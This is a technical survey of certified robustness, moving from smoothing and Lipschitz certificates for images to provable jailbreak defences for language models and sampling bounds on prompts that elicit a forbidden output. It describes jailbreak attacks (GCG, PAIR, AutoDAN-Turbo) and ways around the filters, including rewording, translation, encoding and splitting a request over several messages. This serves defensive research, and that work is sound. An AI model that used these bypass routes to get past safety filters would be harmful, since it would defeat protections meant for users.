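- Robustness: if an answer has a share of at least ½ + s of the noise at x, it keeps at least half at every input within ε of x.
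- Usefulness: for any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some base model has vote shares that differ by at least ℓ between them.

The usefulness condition is very weak, excluding only noise so wide that no test could tell two distant inputs apart. Yet if s is small enough relative to ℓ, the theorem implies that ε is at most of order 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) for p above 2, and at most a constant for p of 2 or less. Gaussian noise achieves this bound up to a constant factor.

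The proof treats smoothing as a map from inputs to distributions of noisy copies. If d different pixels each change by 1, the largest-change distance between the old and new inputs is still 1, whichever direction each pixel moves. The distance between distributions is the amount of probability that has to move, and under this distance d displacements in random directions typically add up to at least about √d times the size of one. Any map from inputs to distributions must therefore distort distances by a factor of about √d.

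Different noise can still improve the constant. Yang and colleagues measured distance as the sum of the absolute changes and found that replacing the Laplace noise of earlier work with uniform noise raised certified accuracy at radius 4 from 14% to 25% on ImageNet and from 3% to 18% on CIFAR-10.

The theorem assumes that the certificate uses only the vote share of the top answer and that there are only two possible answers. A method that collects more information about the base model could therefore do better. Yang and colleagues mention a "full-information" algorithm by Dvijotham and colleagues, which computes many statistics of the base model's outputs but is about 100 times slower. They also suggest looking for schemes designed for many classes, though existing multi-class certificates compare only the top two answers and so face the same limit. Schemes for many classes are unlikely to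 help with suppression, because a vote on whether to withhold one output has exactly two answers.

### From one input to all inputs

A developer who wants a global certificate might try to join many local ones until they cover the whole input space. Suppose each certified ball has radius r, and together they must cover a ball of radius R. In d dimensions volume is proportional to the d-th power of the radius, so each small ball fills at most (r/R)ᵈ of the large one. The number of certificates is therefore at least

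N ≥ (R/r)ᵈ

In d = 3,072 dimensions, covering a ball of radius R = 10r with certified balls of radius r takes at least 10³⁰⁷² certificates. Covering a ball only 7% wider than the certified ones takes more than 10⁹⁰. By the same volume argument, covering every valid CIFAR-10 image with balls of radius 1 takes more than 10³⁴⁶⁵ balls.

Errors in the individual certificates are a much smaller problem. To keep the total chance of a false certificate at 0.001, each of 10³⁰⁷² smoothing certificates can have at most a 10⁻³⁰⁷⁵ chance of being false. If the model gives the same result on every noisy copy of an input, certifying the same radius then takes about 100 million copies per input instead of 100,000. This is a thousand times as much computation per input, but that factor is negligible beside the number of inputs.

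Covering the inputs of interest takes fewer balls if they lie near a low-dimensional set. With k dimensions in place of d, R = 10r requires about 10ᵏ balls. For the three estimates of the dimension of a class of photographs given earlier (4.5, 98 and 260), that is about 30,000, 10⁹⁸ and 10²⁶⁰ balls. But such a cover protects only a thin layer around ordinary photographs, and an attacker can submit an input outside it.

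A deployed system could instead certify each input as it arrives. This is useful for ordinary robustness, because if the attacker made only a small change, the model would have given the original image the same label. It adds little for suppression, because running the model already shows whether it produces the output on this input, and the certificate covers only nearby inputs.

### The cost of sampling, and cheaper substitutes

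Even a single certificate is slow to compute. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. They multiplied the number of images by the 110 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues reported on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti, a graphics card from 2018. Newer hardware is faster, but the method still runs the base model up to 100,000 times per image.

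Three methods from 2026 reduce this computation, but all of them weaken the guarantee. Park and colleagues train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the clean image in a single pass. They sample the true votes on held-out images, measure how far the surrogate overestimates the shares, and choose an offset δ that covers most of these errors. If the surrogate predicts a share of q, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(q − δ). On CIFAR-10, this certified 70.26% of images correctly with a positive radius, compared with 70.88% for sampling with 10,000 copies. Training the surrogate takes as much computation as the method saves over 50,000 to 100,000 images.

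With ordinary sampling, the chance of a false certificate is at most α for every input, including one chosen by an attacker, because fresh noise is drawn each time. The surrogate's guarantee is an average over inputs that resemble the held-out ones. An attacker can look for inputs on which the surrogate is wrong, and the guarantee would still hold even if every such attack succeeded. Park and colleagues allow a failure rate of 25% in their main results, for both the surrogate and the sampling baseline, and also test rates down to 1%.

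Zargarbashi and colleagues make a similar tradeoff. Their proxy reduces the number of passes through the network from 2,000 to 51, of which 50 determine the label and one determines whether to certify it. They describe the result as a relaxation from a sound certificate to a "marginal" error bound, which again holds only on average over inputs.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* takes 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 123.5 seconds for sampling. It draws its samples from a simple distribution fitted to a linear approximation of the network, so its confidence bound applies to that distribution, not to the network's actual vote. The supporting theorem bounds the gap between the fitted distribution and the linear model's output only up to an unspecified constant, and it doesn't cover the error of the linear approximation.

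This error can be large. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, sampling with σ = 0.5 certifies the smoothed model as correct on 8.4% of images at radius 0, while the approximation reports 85.4%. Most of the extra certificates can't be valid for the smoothed model, so the method's high certified accuracy is not comparable with results from sampling.

### Certificates from a limit on slope

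Lipschitz networks avoid sampling altogether. Suppose a network computes a score f(x) and gives the unwanted output only when f(x) is above zero. If its Lipschitz constant is at most L, then for any two inputs

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

If the score f has Lipschitz constant L and f(x) = −m, then f stays negative at every input closer than m/L to x. This distance is the certified radius, and computing it takes one pass through the network. L applies everywhere, but the margin m has to be computed at each input, so the certificate is still local and the covering problem remains.

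For a classifier with many scores, the margin is the gap between the top score and another label's score. If the vector of scores has Lipschitz constant L in Euclidean distance, the gap between any two scores has constant at most √2·L, so the certified radius is the margin divided by √2·L. Ordinary robustness uses the margin over the runner-up, but suppression can use the margin over the unwanted label, whose score is often much lower, which makes the radius larger.

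Smoothing also certifies a radius by dividing a margin by a Lipschitz constant. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that if p is an answer's vote share, Φ⁻¹(p) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ, whatever the base model. Dividing the margin Φ⁻¹(p) by 1/σ gives the usual smoothing radius, σΦ⁻¹(p).

Nearly every standard image network has a Lipschitz constant, but its value is usually unknown and probably large. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid upper limit, but this limit is often so loose that the certified radius is close to zero. A large margin alone does not ensure a large radius. In one example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, and the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the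 same image.

Such networks typically use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Each layer then has a constant of exactly 1, so the product of the constants is also 1. Training also has to reward large margins, because a network with a small constant and tiny margins has valid but useless certificates.

### LipNeXt

The largest Lipschitz image classifiers so far come from *LipNeXt* (January 2026). Earlier designs recomputed an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained numbers at every training step, which is slow. *LipNeXt* instead updates the matrices directly while keeping them orthogonal. It also replaces convolutions, which mix neighbouring pixels, with shifts of some of the data by one position. This choice is motivated by a theorem in the paper, which shows that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it shifts the image and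 perhaps flips its sign.

On ImageNet, the paper trains separate models for two radii. Prior results are for networks trained without extra generated images:

| Model | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prior network | 36/255 (0.14) | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| *LipNeXt*, 1 billion parameters | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| *LipNeXt*, 2 billion parameters | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
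| Best prior network | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| *LipNeXt*, 1 billion parameters | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| *LipNeXt*, 2 billion parameters | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Smoothing remains well ahead of Lipschitz certificates on accuracy. Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of images correctly at radius 1 in 2019, and Zargarbashi and colleagues certified 56.08% at radius 0.14. Unlike Lipschitz certificates, smoothing certificates rely on sampling, so each has a small chance of being wrong.

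The paper trained models of different sizes on 400 of the ImageNet classes and certified them at radius 1. With 32 layers, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, a gain of 1.6 to 2.0 points per doubling of the parameters. Depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 64 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.9%, and 128 layers gave 26.8%. Among models with a billion parameters, 32 layers worked best.

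On the full ImageNet, doubling the model from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points of certified accuracy at radius 1. If every further doubling added as much, matching the 37% that smoothing reached in 2019 would take about 11 more doublings, to several trillion parameters. This extrapolation is crude because it rests on two models, and more data could change it. An earlier network with 86 million parameters reached 40.7% at radius 36/255 after training on additional generated images. On CIFAR-10 without such images, enlarging *LipNeXt* from 64 to 256 million parameters raised ordinary accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. The paper attributes such drops to overfitting on a small dataset.

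A certificate described as deterministic can still be wrong if its computation is flawed or imprecise. Brau and colleagues describe flaws that Tobler and colleagues found in the reference code for *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that radius. The power method, a common way to estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early underestimates L and inflates every radius. *LipNeXt* doesn't depend on that method, but it trains with low-precision arithmetic and approximates its matrix updates, restoring exact orthogonality only at the end of each pass through the data. Its certificates are guaranteed to hold only if someone also bounds the rounding errors.

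### Why smoothness may require size

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, give a theoretical reason to expect that smooth networks must be large. Consider a family of functions with p adjustable parameters (p no longer denotes a norm or a vote share) and n training examples of dimension d. Any function in the family that fits the examples more closely than the noise in their labels allows must have a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of

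√(nd/p)

A model with about n parameters, enough to fit n training examples, has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √d, where d is the input dimension. Keeping the constant at a fixed size takes about nd parameters.

The argument, which *The Price of Robustness* (2026) also sets out, runs as follows if we ignore constants and logarithms and scale the inputs to a typical length of 1:

1. Isoperimetry makes smooth functions nearly constant on most inputs. A function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its average by more than t with probability at most about exp(−dt²/L²).
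2. The labels contain random noise. To fit them too closely, a function has to follow that noise across the n examples, and a nearly constant function rarely does. For one fixed function, the probability is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A family with p parameters contains roughly eᵖ functions that differ noticeably. One of them is likely to succeed only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

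The original proof requires that the inputs satisfy an isoperimetric condition, the labels be noisy, and the function change smoothly with parameters of limited size. It also measures error by squared differences, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that Das and colleagues have since extended the law to common classification losses.

The isoperimetric condition is the most doubtful assumption for photographs, which may occupy a very small part of the input space. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that on general distributions, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. A related lower bound that doesn't require isoperimetry grows only as n^(1/d). For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound constrains very little in high dimensions.

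For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, nd is about 150 million. For ImageNet, with about 1.3 million training images, it is about 190 billion, nearly a hundred times the number of parameters in the largest *LipNeXt* model. This fits with Lipschitz networks doing much better on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, and with ImageNet models still improving as they get larger. But the comparison is rough because the law's constants are unknown, and the model size it gives is necessary but not sufficient.

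Under the law, the network needs extra parameters because it must still do its ordinary work accurately. Suppression alone doesn't require them, since a score that is always "no" has a Lipschitz constant of zero and needs no parameters.

### Transformers

Language models use transformers, which combine information from different tokens through an operation called attention. Attention multiplies numbers computed from the input by each other, so, like x², whose slope keeps increasing with x, it has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Brau and colleagues describe several replacements for attention. One scores pairs of tokens by their squared distance, but its Lipschitz bound grows with the length of the text. As of October 2026, they knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

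*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) measured how much accuracy language models lose when their Lipschitz constants are limited. A small transformer with a constant below 2 predicted the next token of Shakespeare's text correctly 60% of the time. On internet text, a model with 145 million parameters and a constant below 10 reached 21% accuracy. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% required raising the proved limit on the constant to 10²⁶⁴.

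That number is an upper limit on the model's sensitivity, which may be far lower. But a certificate can use only the proved limit, so a margin of 10 would give a radius of about 10⁻²⁶³. To cover the replacement of even one token, the margin would have to exceed the limit times the distance between the two tokens' embeddings.

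## Certificates for prompts within a few edits of a known one

Certificates for prompts avoid Lipschitz limits and count edits directly. They delete, hide or replace parts of the text instead of adding Gaussian noise.

Most of these certificates also start from a request the system should refuse, rather than an ordinary input such as a photograph, and cover attempts to disguise that request. Much of this work responds to GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a 2023 attack that uses a model's gradients to find a string of tokens, often gibberish, that makes the model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of the request.

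### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, defend against such additions with a procedure called erase-and-check. It needs a safety filter, which labels a text harmful or harmless, and a maximum number of deletions d. For text added at the end of a request, it works as follows:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter again, then delete the last two, and so on up to the last d.
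3. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. Otherwise pass it to the model.

Let P be a harmful request that the filter flags, and suppose an attacker appends a string of at most d tokens to P. One of the shortened versions is then exactly P, so the filter flags it and the system rejects the prompt, whatever the added string contains. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and d = 20, the guarantee covers about 10⁹⁰ possible additions to each request.

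This simple rule works because attackers want harmful requests to look harmless, and hardly anyone gains from making harmless requests look harmful. A single flag can therefore be enough to reject a prompt. Kumar and colleagues prove that a majority vote over the same shortened prompts could certify additions of at most d/2 tokens.

If the filter misses P, the theorem gives no protection for P or for any prompt built on it. The certified accuracy is therefore the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests, whatever the value of d. Meta's language model Llama 2 flagged 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. DistilBERT, a much smaller network that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task, flagged all 120 of its test requests. At 95% confidence, a perfect score on 120 requests is compatible with a true rate as low as 97.5% on similar ones.

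For the access code, the filter could be an exact search for "audit override nine". The assistant might also give the code when a stray word interrupts the phrase, as in "audit the override nine". An exact search alone misses that prompt, but erase-and-check catches it if it also deletes words from the middle of the prompt.

### The cost of checking every deletion

Text appended at the end needs only d + 1 checks. If the attacker can insert one block of tokens anywhere, the system has to try deleting every block of up to d tokens. If the attacker can scatter the tokens, it has to try every subset of up to d tokens. For a submitted prompt of 100 tokens and d = 3, that makes

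1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751 checks

The number rises steeply with d:

| Added tokens | At the end | One block anywhere | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 4 | 298 | 166,751 |
| Up to 6 | 7 | 586 | 1.3 billion |
| Up to 20 | 21 | 1,811 | 7 × 10²⁰ |

Using DistilBERT as the filter and one NVIDIA A100 graphics card, Kumar and colleagues needed at most 0.3 seconds per prompt to check for a single block of up to 30 tokens. Checking for up to six scattered tokens took 28 seconds, even though their test prompts averaged only about 14 tokens. That check means testing 6,476 versions of a 14-token prompt, or 1.3 billion versions of a 100-token prompt.

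They also tried checking a random 30% of the versions with text deleted from the end. This caught over 90% of GCG prompts in less than 0.03 seconds, but it gives no certificate, because the version with exactly the adversarial text removed may be among those skipped.

Each extra check also adds a chance of rejecting a harmless prompt. "Does the audit override take nine days?" contains the forbidden phrase if "take" is deleted. If a filter wrongly flagged one harmless text in a thousand, and its errors were independent, 21 checks would reject about 2% of harmless prompts and 166,751 checks would reject nearly all of them. Real errors are correlated, and training can reduce them. After Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts, it accepted at least 98% of harmless prompts when they tested deletions of up to 30 tokens from the end.

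### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) takes a majority vote over the model's replies instead of filtering prompts. It makes N copies of the prompt, replaces q% of the characters in each copy with random ones, and sends every copy to the model. A judge labels each reply as a jailbreak or not, and SmoothLLM returns a random reply from the majority group.

The procedure resembles randomized smoothing, but its guarantee depends on an assumed property of the attack instead of a measured vote. If a suffix S makes a harmful request succeed, Robey and colleagues call S "k-unstable" when changing k or more of its characters always makes the attack fail and changing fewer never does. Let α be the probability that one noisy copy fails to jailbreak the model. Under this assumption, α is the chance that the noise changes at least k characters of S. The defence succeeds when at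 least half the copies are harmless, which has probability

Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

GCG suffixes are fragile. They worked on 98% of requests to Vicuna, an open chat model, and 51% of requests to Llama 2. Changing 10% of the suffix's characters cut these rates to below 1% for some kinds of noise. But the definition of k-unstable requires more than fragility: every other string of the same length that differs from S in at least k characters must fail for this request. All the working suffixes of that length must then be within k − 1 characters of S, so the assumption, taken literally, excludes scattered eliciting regions. AmpleGCG, another attack that Robey and colleagues tested, is a model trained to generate suffixes. If it finds two working suffixes for the same request that have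 the same length and differ in k or more characters, neither is k-unstable.

Robey and colleagues describe the assumption as simplifying and use the formula mainly to choose N and q. The defence requires N runs of the model per prompt. It also reduces performance on harmless prompts, because the noise damages them too. With 20 copies and q = 5, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

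### Attacks that fade gradually

In November 2025, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, replaced the sharp threshold with a measured curve. They took 500 harmful requests and attacked the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna with GCG and with PAIR, which uses a second language model to reword a request until it works. They then changed k characters and recorded how often the attacks still succeeded. For GCG on Llama 2, with changes at scattered positions, the success rate was about

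0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

It never reaches zero, so strict k-instability fails for every k. In their weaker definition, a suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once the noise has changed at least k characters of the suffix. This gives

α ≥ (1 − ε) × Pr[the noise changes at least k characters of the suffix]

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation accepts ε = 0.05 and wants the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time. The curve falls below 0.05 at k = 5.49, so k is rounded up to 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the noise changes 24. The probability that at least six of those changes fall in the suffix is 0.978, which makes α at least 0.929. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest using ten copies, which by the formula would fail about twice in 100,000 attempts. Two copies would succeed 99.5% of the time.

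The weak point is the estimate of ε, which is defined for a single suffix but estimated from a curve that averages over many. Suppose 5% of suffixes survive the noise every time and the other 95% never do. The average success rate is still 5%, but the vote fails on every suffix that survives, however many copies it uses. The true failure rate would be 5% instead of 0.002%, and an attacker could search for suffixes that survive. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that attackers don't adapt in this way within a single vote, and they note that the curve must be refitted for each model and attack. PAIR's success rate fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off higher, as expected for an attack that depends on meaning instead of exact characters.

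### Noise-augmented alignment

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, claim a guarantee closer to an image certificate, in which the system's refusal cannot change if the number of replaced tokens stays within a certified radius. Their system makes 100,000 copies of the prompt, keeping the fixed instructions but hiding a random part of the user's text in each, and takes a vote over the model's results. Ordinary models do badly on text with gaps, so they first fine-tune Llama 3 8B to recognise harmful requests from partial text. With 70% of the user's tokens visible, they report a median certified radius of 8 tokens, and an average of 14.6 in their tests with GCG.

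These radii don't follow from the proof. Let ρ be the probability that a copy hides all r of the replaced tokens. Copies that hide them are identical before and after the attack. In the worst case, the attack flips every other copy, which moves a share 1 − ρ of the vote from refusal to compliance. Refusal is therefore certain to win only if its original lead was more than 2(1 − ρ). The proof derives this condition, but the theorem requires only a lead of more than 1 − 2ρ.

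With 70% of tokens visible, a single replaced token is hidden in 30% of copies. The proof then requires a lead of 1.4 in the vote, but a lead can't exceed 1. A model that refuses unless one particular token is visible is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. It refuses every copy of a prompt without that token. If an attacker replaces one of the prompt's tokens with it, 70% of the copies show it and the vote flips.

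Even the weaker condition would not support the reported figures. With 100,000 copies and the paper's 99.9% confidence level, a unanimous vote at this level of visibility would give a radius of at most 7, regardless of prompt length.

The method can give valid certificates if it hides much more of the text, since over half the copies must hide every replaced token. Certifying ten replacements in a 100-token prompt would require leaving at most six tokens visible in each copy. With six visible, the model would have to refuse about 98% of the copies. Cheng and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 68.3% with 90% of the tokens visible but 34.2% with only 10% visible. The theorem also covers only replaced tokens, whereas a GCG suffix adds new ones.

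The measured results are better than the certificate guarantees. At 70% visibility, GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the time per reply rose from 0.85 to 1.95 seconds. The full set of certification runs took about 450 GPU-hours.

### Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing

Random characters also make harmless prompts hard to read. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) therefore votes over rewrites that keep the meaning. Lin, Niu and colleagues combine the two ideas in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026). They damage some characters or words in each copy, then repair it by correcting the spelling, paraphrasing, summarising or otherwise rewriting it. The system then takes a vote over the model's answers to the repaired copies.

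The guarantee has no radius. If the model refuses one processed copy with probability α, the vote refuses with probability at least 1 − ε whenever

α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N))

For ten copies and ε = 0.05, the formula requires α to be at least 0.89. The exact binomial calculation requires only about 0.70, so the bound is valid but loose. Lin and colleagues also test a faster setting with two copies, for which the formula requires α to exceed 1 and so guarantees nothing.

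The larger difficulty is that α is defined for a single prompt, and the theorem doesn't identify any set of prompts for which α is high enough. Lin and colleagues assume that α rises by at least L for each unit of added noise. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but that term normally means a maximum rate of change. Their argument depends on a minimum rate, and nobody has proved one for any language model.

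Their experiments compare the methods on Vicuna. The first three columns of numbers give the share of attacks that succeeded, and the last column gives accuracy on a test of following ordinary instructions. AutoDAN-Turbo is an attack that combines many jailbreak strategies.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
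| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 19.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing clearly preserves ordinary performance best. Erase-and-check halves it, a much larger loss than its results on simple harmless prompts suggest. Both methods stop GCG completely here, but more than a third of AutoDAN-Turbo attacks still succeed. Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing took 7.7 seconds per prompt with ten copies, compared with 0.7 seconds with one.

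### Rewordings are new centres

Suppose someone did prove a radius of 10 substitutions around one 100-token prompt, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The number of prompts within that distance is about

C(100, 10) × 50,000¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10⁶⁰

There are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, prompts of that length, so the certificate covers about one in 10⁴¹⁰ of them. A trillion such certificates would cover at most one in 10³⁹⁸. Attempts to cover the space of images fail for the same reason.

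Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, so the fraction alone makes the certificate look worse than it is. But the certificate also misses most prompts with the same meaning. If 40 of the 100 tokens each have one acceptable synonym, the request has about a trillion equivalent wordings, and 99.9% of them differ from the original in more than 10 places. A translation or an encoded version may share no tokens with the original. Prompts this far from the original need their own certificates. Even "audit override 9" is outside the guarantee of an erase-and-check system whose filter looks only for "audit override nine", because no deletion turns "9" into "nine".

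Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested this weakness on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They used 100 jailbreak prompts, most of them from public sources, in which the harmful meaning runs through the whole text. The prompts' average success rate was 13.3% with no defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.2% with erase-and-check. Four of the models refused all 100 prompts without a defence, so all the undefended successes came from the other two.

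Attacks succeeded equally often whether erase-and-check could remove 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, and the filter gave every version of a prompt the same label. This is consistent with the theorem of Kumar and colleagues, which assumes that some deletion leaves a request the filter recognises. In a separate test, Pratap and colleagues spread requests over four messages, and 42.1% of these attacks succeeded even though a monitor read the whole conversation. A certificate for single prompts doesn't cover such attacks either.

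Distances based on meaning might eventually work better than edit counts. *CluCERT* (2025) argues that random word edits produce certificates that are ineffective against changes that preserve meaning. Its method filters the input to keep its core meaning, then computes the certified radius on the filtered text. A guarantee for the user's original prompt therefore also needs a proof about what the filter does to other wordings.

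### When the attacker only adds text

Erase-and-check is most useful when the filter reliably recognises the plain request and the attacker can only add to it. GCG adds a suffix to the request, and the same suffix can work for several requests and models, so people can copy one without knowing how to make it. The guarantee also holds against suffixes that nobody has found yet. It covers additions to every request that the filter flags, not just those on a test list, so if the filter recognises a translation of a request, additions to that translation are covered too.

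A developer can drop the limit on the length of text added at the end. The system then runs the filter on every opening portion of the prompt, which takes n checks for a prompt of n tokens. If the prompt starts with a request that the filter flags, the system rejects it whatever follows. This causes more false alarms, since "How do I pick a lock screen wallpaper?" begins with "How do I pick a lock". An attacker can also put the extra text before the request, and then the system needs the checks for a block anywhere in the prompt, which take more computation.

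## Bounding the measure of an eliciting region by sampling

Sampling needs only a distribution D over prompts, whereas edit certificates need a known request to start from. The tester draws prompts from D, runs the system on each and counts how many elicit the output. The count gives a distributional certificate at a stated confidence. Because the tester never looks inside the system, the result doesn't depend on the model's size or the number of input dimensions.

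### What a clean test proves

If the region has measure μ, the chance that n independent draws all miss it is (1 − μ)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can reject, at 95% confidence, every μ for which this chance is below 0.05. That leaves

μ ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

where the 3 comes from ln 20 ≈ 3.0. Showing that at most one prompt in a million elicits the access code therefore takes about three million clean samples. At 99.9% confidence it takes 6.9 million. The same formula limited the radius of smoothing certificates, with noisy copies of one image in place of prompts.

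A company that handles ten requests a second collects three million in three and a half days. To support a bound of 10⁻⁹, it would need nine and a half years of traffic without a leak.

A system can also fail this test when the claim is true. If the true measure is one in two million, three million draws are all clean only 22% of the time. For the system to pass 95% of the time, the true measure has to be about 58 times smaller than the bound the company wants to prove.

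The confidence level assumes one test of one fixed system. Suppose a developer retrains after every failed test and stops when a version passes. If each of 20 versions has an eliciting region with a measure of exactly one in a million, the chance that at least one of them passes is 64%, compared with 5% for a single version.

If the assistant samples its replies and the tester draws one reply per prompt, the bound applies to the average probability of a leak across prompts. An average of one in a million could mean that every prompt leaks the code with that probability, or that one prompt in a million always leaks it. The second case is worse because anyone who learns that prompt gets the code on the first attempt.

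### When some samples fail

For a test with failures, the usual tool is the interval that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. Suppose k of n samples elicit the output. The upper limit is the measure at which a count of k or fewer would have probability 2.5%, and the lower limit is the measure at which a count of k or more would have probability 2.5%. The interval contains the true measure at least 95% of the time, for any n and any true value. For a million samples, it gives:

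| Eliciting prompts found | Lower limit, per million | Upper limit, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 | 122 |

The upper limit for a clean test is 3.7 instead of 3.0 because only half of the interval's 5% error applies to the upper side. A tester who wants only an upper limit can use all 5% there, which gives 3.0.

Sampling can refute a claim of suppression much faster than it can support one. If the region has measure 0.01, 299 draws will find an eliciting prompt with probability 95%, and that one prompt disproves the global claim whatever distribution it came from. Failing to find an eliciting prompt never proves the global claim, because such prompts may be too rare for the test to find. For example, if only prompts containing "audit override nine" elicit the code, a test with three million uniformly random prompts has about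 a 1 in 230,000 chance of finding one.

### Certificates over distributions of prompts

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to language models with a tool called LLMCert-B. The unwanted output is a biased pair of replies. The tool gives the model two prompts that differ only in the group mentioned, such as a man or a woman in the same profession, and an automatic detector checks whether the replies treat the groups differently.

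The randomness comes from a prefix, which they add to both prompts. They use three distributions of prefixes:

- Random tokens, in a string of fixed length.
- Mixtures of jailbreaks. The sampler starts from a well-known jailbreak, inserts instructions from others at random and replaces a few tokens.
- Noisy jailbreaks. The sampler adds small random numbers to the jailbreak's embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts its tokens. This requires access to the model's internals.

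Each certificate uses 50 prefixes and a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, and takes one to two minutes to compute. The main results cover 250 pairs of prompts about gender and 48 about race, on nine models from 2023 and 2024. The table below shows the gender results for five of those models. The last two columns show the lower and upper limits, averaged over the 250 certificates.

| Model | Unbiased, no prefix | Unbiased, original jailbreak | Random tokens | Mixtures of jailbreaks |
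|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 93–100% | 92–100% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 41.0% | 92–100% | 22–42% |

The GPT-4 row shows that sampling from a distribution of prompts can find failures that a fixed test rarely triggers. The original jailbreak almost never worked on GPT-4, but random variations of it worked often enough to lower the average upper limit to 96%.

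When all 50 samples are unbiased, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/50), or 92.9%, so no model in the table could have scored higher than "93–100%". Even that score is compatible with bias on 7% of prefixes. Raising the lower limit to 99.9% would take about 3,700 samples per certificate, all unbiased. The limits also apply only to the detector's verdicts on bias, which agreed with human judgement in 76% of cases on the gender prompts.

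Chaudhary and colleagues state that their certificates concern average behaviour, because none of the three distributions is provably the worst case. A certificate for mixtures of jailbreaks applies to an attacker who draws prefixes from that mixture, but not to one who searches for a prefix that works.

### Estimates below the reach of sampling

A tester who cannot run three million samples, or three billion, can try to estimate the measure indirectly. Wu and Hilton compared two methods for doing this on transformers with one, two and four layers. They limited each method to about 65,000 model runs per estimate, too few for ordinary sampling to find the rare outputs in the study. They checked the estimates against 4.3 billion random samples for each model and distribution.

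Importance sampling draws prompts from a different distribution q, under which the output is more common, and corrects for the change. If p is the original distribution,

Pr[M(x) = t] = average over x drawn from q of (p(x)/q(x)) × 1[M(x) = t]

where the last factor is 1 if the model outputs t and 0 otherwise. For the access code, q might insert "audit override nine" into half of its prompts. About half of the draws then elicit the code, each with a weight of about 3 × 10⁻¹², and the average is the correct 1.5 × 10⁻¹² after only a few hundred draws. But this q works only because its designer already knows the phrase. Wu and Hilton find a suitable q automatically, using the model's gradients to favour tokens that make the target more likely. One version adjusts each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time much as GCG does.

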